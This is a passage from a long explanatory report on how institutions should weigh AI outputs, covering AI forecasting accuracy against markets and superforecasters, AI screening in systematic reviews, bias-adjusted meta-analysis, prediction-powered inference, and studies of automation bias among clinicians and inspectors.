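| ForecastGym | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.043 | 0.034 | 0 |

In the heavily traded markets, the AI was only a little less accurate than the market and often disagreed with it. In ForecastGym, the AI was much less accurate and disagreed less. Tao and colleagues tried only two weights, but their figures imply that no positive weight would have helped on the final forecasts. With the earlier forecasts included, the AI's best weight is about 0.02. With 144 questions, the true best weight could be somewhat higher.

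### Why the AI knew less in ForecastGym

Alur and colleagues' system could search, read the results and then search again, while the ForecastGym models had to work from search results that the researchers had collected in advance. Using fixed results made the comparison between the ForecastGym models fair, but it also meant that a model couldn't look for a missing fact.

Tao and colleagues had an AI model examine the cases in which forecasts trailed the market badly. The model attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000 copies, so no reweighting of them could have produced the 61,000 it sold. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000.

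The misreadings could also be serious. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. The models had all read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so only exactly 226 ships would make the answer yes. Three still gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market's probability was 6%.

The gap also depended on the subject. On standard sports bets, which made up more than half the cases, the models came within 0.004 of the market's Brier score. They did much worse on topics such as album sales, review scores and awards. An institution could use a separate weight for each type of question, as a hurricane centre can for track and intensity.

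Letting the AI choose how much weight to give its own forecast didn't solve the problem. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was shown the market price, it kept about half of its disagreement with the market, in effect giving its own forecast about half the weight. The best weight for the models' average forecast was close to zero. Seeing the price improved Gemini's Brier score by 0.018, but the score was still 0.010 worse than the market's.

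### When the best forecaster beats the average

Averaging sometimes does harm because one source is much better than the others. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked AI models and people to rank 30 technology projects by how much money each would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The models and people read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words while fundraising was still under way. The researchers registered the predictions before anyone knew the results.

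They scored each ranking by its correlation with the actual order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual order |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best of three investors with business-school training | 0.45 |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 |
| Gemini and the best investor, averaged | 0.67 |
| Three best models, averaged | 0.69 |
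| Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, averaged | 0.77 |

Gemini did better alone than in any combination except its average with GPT-5 Mini. That average was only slightly better than Gemini alone, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Equal weighting explains the poor result for Gemini and the investor. Their scores imply a correlation of about 0.58 between their two rankings. At that correlation, the best weight for the investor is close to zero, but the average gave the investor half. The investor had read the same summary as Gemini and had no private information. An investor who had met the founders might have deserved more weight.

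The result is weaker evidence for relying on one model than it seems, because Csaszar and colleagues could identify the best model only after the projects had finished. In a second test with 26 projects, GPT-5-high scored 0.69 and Gemini, which had won the first test, scored 0.63. Someone who had picked Gemini for its earlier win would have missed the best model. Tests should compare an average with the source that an institution would have chosen in advance.

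The right weights also depend on how success is measured. The managers' combined ranking was poor overall, but its top five projects raised 85% as much money as the actual top five, while the best investor's top five raised only 50% as much. A fund that can back only five projects should weight each source by how well it picks the top projects, because the correlation across the whole list could be misleading.

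### How AI compares with superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. If AI forecasts are now as good as theirs, an institution has less reason to give an AI system's forecasts a low starting weight.

Some claims that AI matches superforecasters rest on questions that had already been settled when the AI was tested. Alur and colleagues gave their system a Brier score of 0.108 on one ForecastBench set, against 0.111 for superforecasters, a difference that could be chance. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions such comparisons because later news can leak into the AI's searches. When Tao and colleagues repeated some of their searches after the events, using date filters meant to exclude later pages, the results from one service practically revealed the answer to 92% of the questions. Alur and colleagues checked for leaks and estimated that correcting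 for them, even under harsh assumptions, would worsen their system's score by less than 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, has tracked the narrowing gap between AI models and human superforecasters. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, it reported that superforecasters were 0.017 Brier points ahead. In July 2026, it concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the results were more consistent with equality than with AI being better.

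*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The newest AI systems and those superforecasters answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. This is a serious weakness, even though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in raising it. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

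ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for some questions, which makes copying the price a strong strategy. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August could be shown to beat the price they were given. The superforecasters' median and an AI system called Cassi came closest.

Better evidence comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, where professional forecasters and AI systems predict the same future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems.

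| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of 0 would mean that the teams did equally well. The latest gap is far too small to show that the professionals are still ahead, but it doesn't prove that the teams are equal. Over the four seasons in 2024 and 2025, the margin of error was roughly 9 to 11 points either way. If it was similar in summer 2026, either team could really be several points better. Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual AI system.

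If a human team and an AI system really are equally accurate, the formula for mixing probabilities gives each a weight of one half, however much they disagree. The disagreement affects only how much averaging improves the Brier score, which is by a quarter of *D*. If they disagreed as much as the AI and the heavily traded markets did, their average would score about 0.011 better than either alone.

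An institution can't assume that its own AI system should get half the weight. Wilson found that a team of all 274 AI systems in the summer tournament scored −12.1 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best. Most institutions' staff aren't superforecasters either. A forecasting centre should therefore have its staff and its AI system answer the same live questions, and use their scores to decide how far to move from equal weights.

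## AI outputs in systematic reviews and statistical estimates

A systematic review tries to find and combine all the research on one question. Reviewers may never find out that they missed a study, whereas hurricane forecasters soon learn how far off they were. Reviewers write a plan in advance, search databases, screen every record against fixed criteria, extract data from the studies that qualify, judge how well those studies were done and, where possible, pool the results in a meta-analysis. This often takes more than a year, and much of that time is spent on records that prove irrelevant.

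An institution that uses a review may face two separate questions about AI: how far the reviewers could rely on it to find and read the studies, and how much weight a study deserves when an AI system produced its data. Suppose the food agency commissions a review of whether a new rinse reduces contamination on peppers. A language model might screen the records and find only studies that used ordinary laboratory tests. Or two people might do all the screening and find a study in which software counted the bacteria.

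### What the review bodies allow

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish reviews, took a joint position on AI in November 2025. Their *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr et al., 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity. Authors remain responsible for the result and must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgment, such as whether a study qualifies. How much error they can tolerate depends on who will use the review and for what.

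The statement supports the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis) recommendations. Cochrane reproduces RAISE's five categories for rating AI tools.

| Category | What reviewers may do with the output |
|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use it directly, allowing for known limitations |
| Human verification required | Use it after a person has checked it, typically all of it |
| Requires validation within the review | Use it if a test within the review shows that it performs well enough |
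| Exploratory and supplementary use | Use it as a starting point or an extra, without replacing the usual process |
| Not acceptable for use | Don't rely on it |

The rating depends on the task as well as the type of tool. For example, reviewers may use an AI search agent to get a sense of the literature, but not for the formal search. Flemyng writes in *Right tool, right job* that the current advice for all tools that use language models is to "proceed with mitigations". Reviewers must either check the outputs or validate the tool within their own review. Validation is closer to graded reliance, because the tool's influence then depends on its measured performance on the cases at hand.

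The documents also require human oversight. Flemyng treats authors as having met this requirement if they have justified and reported their use of a tool, even if no one has read every output. Cochrane's group for rapid reviews is stricter. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, it tells authors not to fully automate any step of a review.

RAISE doesn't specify how accurate a tool must be, and Flemyng says reviewers have not agreed on a standard. Cochrane had to choose one for its CESAR study, which compares AI tools with human-only work on updates of real Cochrane reviews. *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which can drop weak tools and add new ones as it runs. The study began with Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and Cochrane expected results in late 2026.

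CESAR drops a screening tool if the tool finds fewer than 80% of relevant studies, or if the upper end of the 95% interval for that share is below 95%. Because a larger test gives a narrower interval, CESAR can treat two tools differently even if both find 90% of relevant studies. It would keep a tool that found 18 of 20, because its true rate could be about 97%, but drop one that found 180 of 200, because its true rate is unlikely to be above 94%.

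Gartlehner explains in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* (CESAR) that the thresholds came partly from a survey of what people expect of AI in reviews. A quarter of respondents would have accepted less than the lower figure, and another quarter wanted more than the higher one. The figures therefore reflect reviewers' expectations rather than how many misses would change a review's conclusion. CESAR is also measuring how errors affect meta-analyses, which could be a better basis for later thresholds.

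### How well AI screens and extracts

People miss studies too. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that one person screening abstracts alone wrongly excludes 13% of the relevant studies. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* found that meta-analyses on sexual signals missed at least 10% of the studies they should have included. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026) write in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* that around 15% of the data items people extract contain errors, mostly minor ones.

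*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora, Cento et al., 2025) describes otto-SR, a system that uses language models for every stage from search to analysis. In screening tests, otto-SR found 96.7% of relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for the usual pair of human screeners. It extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for humans. When the team used it to rerun 12 Cochrane reviews, the pooled results gained statistical significance in two and lost it in one, so the choice of screener can affect a review's conclusions.

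That was the developers' own test, and other evaluations have produced a much wider range of results. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three older models on the titles and abstracts from five reviews. Llama 3.1 found 90% to 100% of the eligible studies, depending on the review, and Qwen 2.5 found 77% to 89%. Newer models may not help much in some fields. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Mäntylä, 2026) tested eight newer models on a set of software engineering reviews. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.365, compared with 0.347 for seven older models. Scores differed more between reviews than between models, which is a good reason to validate a tool within each review.

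The share of relevant studies that AI screening finds also depends on its instructions. In *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery*, AI screening at first found only 73% of them because it applied the criteria too strictly, whereas people tend to keep doubtful abstracts. With looser instructions it found 98%. But the researchers had examined its misses before rewriting the instructions, so the second result is partly a test on cases whose answers they knew. The interval around the 98% was also wide, from 74% to 100%.

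Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as a second screener where a rapid review would have only one. If a person misses 13% of relevant studies and the AI misses 10%, keeping every record that either selects would reduce the share missed to 1.3%, provided their errors are independent. If the AI missed half of the studies that the person missed, that share would be 6.5%.

Two AI screeners provide less protection if they make the same errors. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* used two language models and sent low-confidence cases to people. It acknowledges that both models could confidently reject the same relevant study, which would then not automatically go to a person. It also checked a random sample of records, which can show how often this happens but won't recover most of the lost studies.

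### Why a missed study is worse than a needless inclusion

If a screener keeps an irrelevant record, someone spends a few minutes rejecting it later, but a relevant record that the screener rejects usually disappears from the review. Suppose a search for studies of the rinse returns 5,000 records, 40 of them relevant.

| Tool | Relevant records kept | Irrelevant records kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
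| Lenient | 38 | 1,488 | 70% |
| Strict | 30 | 99 | 98% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 99% |

The lenient tool keeps eight more studies than the strict one, but reviewers have to read 1,389 more irrelevant records, or about 174 for each extra study. At a minute per record, that is roughly three hours of work per study, which seems small for a review that takes a year.

Reviewers who choose a tool by its accuracy can therefore lose a lot of evidence. Even if they count a miss as ten times as bad as a needless inclusion, the strict tool still comes out ahead. The lenient tool wins only if a miss is more than about 174 times as bad. Measures that balance the two kinds of error have a similar problem. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 sets of instructions, which on average found 83.6% of the relevant studies. Those that did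 best on a balanced measure found only 72.2%.

Reviewers should tolerate fewer wrong inclusions as the review progresses, because a study wrongly kept after full-text screening could enter the pooled result. CESAR therefore sets a minimum specificity for full-text screening but not for abstract screening.

Which studies a tool misses can matter more than how many. Suppose ten equally precise trials have tested the rinse. Seven found an average reduction in contamination of 20% and three found an average of 5%, so the pooled reduction is 15.5%. Losing three trials at random would make the interval about 20% wider but wouldn't bias the estimate. If a tool instead misses the three trials that found the smaller reduction, because their abstracts describe the rinse in unusual terms, the pooled reduction rises to 20%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* nearly had a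 similar problem. Its first pass applied fixed rules to 1,743 records and missed three eligible studies, two of them among the more consequential in the review. A second procedure recovered all three.

Extraction errors can do even more damage. A meta-analysis gives precise studies more weight, so an error in a study's precision changes its influence. Suppose each of the ten trials took 100 measurements, and a tool mistakes one trial's standard error for its standard deviation. That trial would seem ten times as precise as it is and would get 100 times the weight of any other, or 92% of the total. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (2026) reports an extraction accuracy of 95.6% for one AI-assisted workflow, but that figure doesn't show whether any of the remaining errors are like this. CESAR separately counts major errors, which could lead to wrong conclusions, and drops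 a tool if they exceed 3%.

### Rating evidence that an AI produced

Even after a perfect search, reviewers must decide how certain the evidence is. Many use GRADE to rate the certainty of all the evidence on one outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials usually start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers can lower the rating, usually by one or two levels, for any of five reasons. They can also raise it, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

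GRADE grew out of research on medical treatments, so applying it to an AI-generated result takes some interpretation.

| Reason for lowering certainty | Usual meaning | Possible meaning for an AI-generated result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the studies push results one way | The model counts too many cases, or people saw its answers before checking them |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree without explanation | Small changes to the model or its instructions change the result |
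| Indirectness | The studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes | Developers tested the model on other kinds of data, or it simulated people instead of measuring them |
| Imprecision | The interval is too wide to support a decision | Too few human-checked cases, however many the AI processed |
| Publication bias | Researchers left some results unpublished | Developers published only good tests, or analysts tried many instructions and reported one |

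Imprecision is the easiest of these to misjudge. An AI system can process so many cases that the usual confidence interval becomes very narrow, but the interval doesn't account for errors the system makes consistently.

The starting level can also be unclear. A randomised trial of the rinse should still start at high if software only counted the bacteria, and reviewers can treat the software's errors as a risk of bias. If a model simulated the bacteria, the result is at best very indirect evidence because nobody measured a real pepper.

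Another limitation of GRADE is that lowering a result's rating from high to moderate certainty warns readers but leaves the estimate unchanged, even if everyone agrees that the estimate is probably too high.

### Adjusting for bias instead of excluding a study

Bias-adjusted meta-analysis changes the estimate itself. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) applied it to eight studies from a British appraisal of a treatment in pregnancy, only one of which was a randomised trial. Expert opinion was used to describe the likely size of each study's biases and the uncertainty around it. These included internal biases, caused by a lack of rigour, and external biases, caused by a lack of relevance.

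In a simple version, a study has an estimate *y* with standard error *s*, and assessors expect a bias of *b* with a standard deviation of *t*. The adjusted estimate is *y* − *b*, and its variance is *s*² + *t*². The study's weight in the meta-analysis falls from 1/*s*² to 1/(*s*² + *t*²).

Suppose a small randomised trial using laboratory tests found that a rinse reduces contamination by 20%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. A large study in which software counted the bacteria found a reduction of 32%, with a standard error of 2 points. Assessors think the software exaggerates the reduction by about 6 points, with a standard deviation of 6 points.

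| Treatment of the software-based study | Its share of the weight | Pooled reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it as it is | 86% | 30% | 27% to 34% |
| Adjust it for bias | 38% | 22% | 15% to 30% |
| Exclude it | 0% | 20% | 10% to 30% |

Adjustment keeps the useful part of the doubtful study, so the final interval is somewhat narrower than the trial alone would give. It also limits how much weight a study can gain by being large. Even if the software counted bacteria on a million peppers, its study would get only 41% of the weight, because more peppers reduce *s* but not *t*.

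Allowing for bias doesn't always weaken an estimated effect. In Turner and colleagues' analysis, it moved the combined estimate about 10% further from no effect, which made the treatment look more effective, but it also almost tripled the variance, which made the estimate less certain.

The assessors' figures can be criticized as guesses, but the alternatives also involve judgments, usually unstated ones. Accepting a study unadjusted assumes that its bias is exactly zero, and excluding it treats the bias as unlimited. Raices Cruz, Troffaes and colleagues (2022), in *A robust Bayesian bias-adjusted random effects model*, suggest using bounds when assessors can't settle on a single description of the bias. If the average exaggeration for the rinse could be anything from 0 to 12 points, the pooled reduction would be between 20% and 25%. An agency that would approve the rinse for any reduction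 above 15% could ignore that disagreement, although it would still have to consider the width of the interval.

Past research can replace some of the guesswork in estimating bias in ordinary trials. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis* cites an analysis of 228 meta-analyses, in which problems with randomisation and blinding were associated with effects about 10% too large on average. An institution can often measure the bias in an AI system's output directly by having people check a random sample.

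### Correcting AI-coded data with a hand-coded sample

Prediction-powered inference makes that measurement part of the estimate. It combines a small sample coded by people with a much larger set coded only by an AI. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and later added a factor that adjusts how much the AI's coding affects the estimate.

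Suppose the food agency has 10,200 written incident reports and wants to know what share of them describe a refrigeration failure.

1. Staff read 200 randomly chosen reports and find a failure in 48, or 24%.
2. A language model codes the same 200 and finds a failure in 52, or 26%, so it seems to overcount by 2 percentage points.
3. The model codes the other 10,000 reports and finds a failure in 29%.
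4. The agency subtracts the overcount from 29% and gets 27%.

The same sum can start from the staff's figure. The model found 3 points fewer failures in the sample than in the other reports, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too few. Adding those 3 points to the staff's 24% gives 27% again. Written this way, the method has room for a tuning factor λ:

estimate = staff's share in the sample + λ × (AI's share in the other reports − AI's share in the sample).

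The agency ignores the AI when λ is 0 and makes the full correction when λ is 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the AI is biased. The bias affects both of the AI's shares equally, so it cancels out.

The best value of λ depends on the correlation *r* between the two codings. If they have the same spread, with *n* hand-coded records and *N* others, it is *r*/(1 + *n*/*N*). The combined data are then worth

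*n* / (1 − *r*² × *N*/(*n* + *N*))

hand-coded records. The table applies this to 200 hand-coded and 10,000 AI-coded records.

| Correlation between the codings | Best λ | Worth in hand-coded records | Worth if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 99 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 219 | 141 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 265 | 196 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 385 | 323 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 971 | 909 |

A correlation of 0.9 makes the data worth nearly five times as many hand-coded records, but a correlation of 0.3 adds the equivalent of only about 20 hand-coded records. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the AI reduces the hand-coding needed by about *r*², which is 81% at a correlation of 0.9 and 9% at 0.3. Tuning matters because, as the last column shows, giving the AI full influence at a correlation of 0.3 is worse than throwing its codings away. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect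 Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) also points out this danger.

A high correlation requires more agreement than people might expect. The correlation is about 0.9 if the staff and the model agree on 192 of the 200 reports (96%), but only about 0.3 if they agree on 148 (74%). A model that never reported a failure would agree with the staff on 76% of the reports while providing no useful information.

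For the incident reports, the staff's sample alone gives an interval of 18% to 30%. With the best λ, the estimate is just under 27%, with an interval of 24% to 29%. Treating the model's 10,000 codings as correct would give an interval of 28% to 30%, which is narrower only because it ignores the overcount.

Adding AI-coded records soon stops helping much. At a correlation of 0.9, the data are as informative as 971 hand-coded records. A million AI-coded records would raise that figure to only about 1,050, while hand-coding another 200 reports would raise it to about 1,800.

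### What breaks the correction

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the method requires the hand-coded records to come from the same population as the others, or the AI's bias may not cancel out. Suppose staff sample only reports in English, where the model overcounts by 2 points, but a third of all reports are in other languages, where it overcounts by 10. The overall overcount is nearly 5 points, so subtracting the full 2 points measured in the sample leaves the estimate almost 3 points too high. Sampling some groups more heavily is fine if the agency knows each report's chance of selection and adjusts for it.

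The model must also process both sets in the same way. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) found that giving a model several records at once could change its decisions, and that the effect varied between reviews. If the agency ran its 200 reports one at a time and the other 10,000 in batches to save money, it would measure the bias of a different procedure from the one it used on the 10,000.

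Similarly, staff shouldn't rewrite the model's instructions until they fit the 200 reports and then use the same reports for the correction, because the model would look more accurate on them than it is on other reports. They need one set of hand-coded reports for improving the instructions and another for measuring the bias.

The hand-coding must also be accurate, because the method estimates what people would have found if they had read everything. If staff overlook a fifth of refrigeration failures, the corrected estimate will also omit a fifth of them, however good the model is.

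Small samples cause other problems. The agency has to estimate the best λ from the same 200 reports. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only marginal gains when the AI's codings were weakly correlated with people's. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the usual intervals become less reliable when few records are coded by hand, and recommends resampling methods instead. If reports from one supplier resemble each other, the agency should analyse them as a group.

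The standard interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. Staff who keep coding until the interval falls below some target will tend to stop when it has done so by chance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) is part of newer work on intervals that remain valid when staff check results as they go.

Even when all these conditions hold, the correction applies only to the total. The agency can report that about 27% of incidents involved a refrigeration failure, but it can't tell which of the model's 10,000 codings are wrong. Somebody would still have to read an individual report before the agency penalised a supplier over it.

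## How people's actual reliance departs from the rule

After the agency calculates a weight for the tool's flag, its officers still have to apply it. The rule is to hold flagged peppers that pass inspection, because their 31% chance of contamination is above the 20% action threshold. An officer who trusts the inspector may release them anyway, while another may hold flagged consignments even after two clean inspections. Experiments have found both kinds of departure, sometimes in the same people.

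### Recording three answers for each case

To measure how much weight officers actually give the AI output, the agency needs the officer's first judgment, the AI output and the final decision for each consignment. It also needs a laboratory result to show which were right. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) that cases where the person and the AI agree from the start provide no information about reliance.

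Suppose inspectors make the final decisions and the agency records 1,000 consignments. At the error rates used so far, the tool and the inspectors would disagree on about 173 of them. The final decisions might look like this.

| First judgment | Tool | Final decision | Number | Effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 40 | Helpful change |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 39 | Inspector rejects good advice |
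| Right | Wrong | Right | 80 | Inspector rejects bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 14 | Harmful change |

The inspectors made 26 more correct decisions than they would have made alone, because 40 of their changes were helpful and 14 were harmful. They switched to the tool's answer in 40 of the 79 cases where only the tool was right (51%) and kept their own answer in 80 of the 94 cases where only they were right (85%). An ideal inspector would score 100% on both measures, while one who always followed the tool would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

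These counts weight all errors equally, but the agency's rule does not. Of the flagged consignments that pass inspection, 69% are clean, so an inspector who follows the rule and holds them will make many changes that are counted as harmful. The agency should therefore also record what its rule required, and give a change that stops a contaminated consignment four times the weight of one that holds a clean consignment.

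For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If an officer expects the peppers to last eight days, the AI's estimate is six and the officer settles on seven and a half, the officer has moved a quarter of the way to the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.25. The weight calculated earlier for such estimates, assuming uncorrelated errors, was 0.69. An average weight can be misleading, because an officer who fully adopts half the estimates and ignores the rest has the same average as one who always moves halfway.

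AI outputs may influence people without changing their decisions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their mammogram assessments after seeing an AI output. When they had changed only their stated confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

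People sometimes make the same mistake as an AI without being influenced by it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accounted for this by randomizing whether doctors could see an AI's suggestions in each consultation. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and an assistant built on language models suggested diagnoses in all of them. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden.

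Without the hidden suggestions, all the matches might have looked like automation bias. The real effect was probably closer to the difference of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant seems to have helped. Doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. However, the unaided doctors couldn't look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

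The agency could run the same kind of test by hiding the flag from officers on a random sample of consignments. It could then compare decisions made with and without the flag to measure how much weight officers actually give it.

### Experiments in which people followed wrong outputs

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions they were told came from an AI. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

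*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear that the first figure in each pair is the radiologists' accuracy with correct advice, not their normal accuracy. The gap between the two figures therefore combines the benefit of good suggestions with the harm of bad ones, and doesn't show how many errors the bad ones caused.

The inexperienced radiologists also gave the wrong rating about a fifth of the time when the suggested rating was correct. Their accuracy across the last 40 mammograms works out at about 62%, whereas accepting every suggestion would have given 70%. The most experienced radiologists reached about 71%. The inexperienced group therefore followed too many wrong suggestions and rejected too many right ones.

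Experience seems to protect people more against false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI's marks and only 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both cases. With 30 readings per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on the experts.

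*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum percentage of tumour cells that one method of sequencing tumour DNA requires.

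In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI; 29 of these changes were helpful and 38 harmful. Yet the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when the experts had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. The AI brought their estimates closer to the truth but made their decisions at the 25% line slightly worse. A laboratory that only needs to know whether a sample passes should care more about the decisions. Since no group repeated the task without the AI, some of the 67 changes may have occurred only because people give different answers on different days.

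In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier figure 0.55. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and often badly wrong on the others, but its estimates influenced the experts on both. A weight near one half was probably too low for the first group and too high for the second. Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The number of harmful changes didn't rise, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, by 27.8 percentage points on average instead of 19.4.

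Other studies have found a better balance between helpful and harmful changes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that 477 of 5,264 assisted readings changed from wrong to right and 4,327 were right both times. At most 460 could have changed from right to wrong, which is fewer than the number corrected. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, 33 of 800 readings by junior doctors went from right to wrong with AI help, but the doctors' most common error fell from 88 cases to 21.

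### Physicians who saw the evidence and kept the label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether people notice a bad tool once they see enough results, as the agency might hope its staff would. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each decided whether to give a fictitious drug to 60 fictitious patients, and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the label made no difference to how well the drug worked.

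| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 70 | 68 |
| Judged effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51 | 47 |
| Correct judgment (0–100) for both groups | 50 | 0 |

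In the first experiment, the physicians' general attitude to AI did not predict how often they gave the drug, and neither did their opinion of this system's reliability, so a survey of their trust would not have revealed the problem.

Some of this reliance was reasonable. On average, each physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, even a careful statistical analysis couldn't rule out a difference of almost 30 percentage points between the two groups. Vinas and colleagues also point out that they didn't tell the physicians whether anyone had validated the system, and that doctors normally have good reason to follow established classifications.

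The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. They saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, and both groups recovered at the same rate. That is usually enough evidence to rule out a benefit of more than about 25 percentage points, but they still judged the drug moderately effective. They gave it mostly to patients with the favourable label, so they saw many recoveries after treatment and had fewer untreated patients in that group for comparison.

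Pooling the records of all 105 physicians in the first experiment would have quickly shown that the label was useless, because it reduces the uncertainty about the difference between the labels to about 3 percentage points. The agency should therefore analyse its officers' results centrally instead of expecting each officer to discover from a few dozen cases that the tool has failed.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

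An accurate tool can go to waste if people rely on it too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's predicted probabilities. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), which puts the number of radiologists at 227, attributes this to automation neglect, meaning they gave the predictions less weight than the evidence justified.

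Agarwal and colleagues also found that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. This can lead them to give the AI too much weight. Their other mistake leads them to give it too little, but the two do not necessarily cancel out.

The stricter food inspector, whose errors overlap with the tool's, shows why they don't. Suppose this inspector ignores the overlap and gives the flag only half its proper weight on the log-odds scale.

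| Result | Correct probability | Ignoring overlap | Ignoring overlap and halving the flag's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector and tool both flag | 59% | 87% | 69% |
| Only the tool flags | 31% | 24% | 10% |

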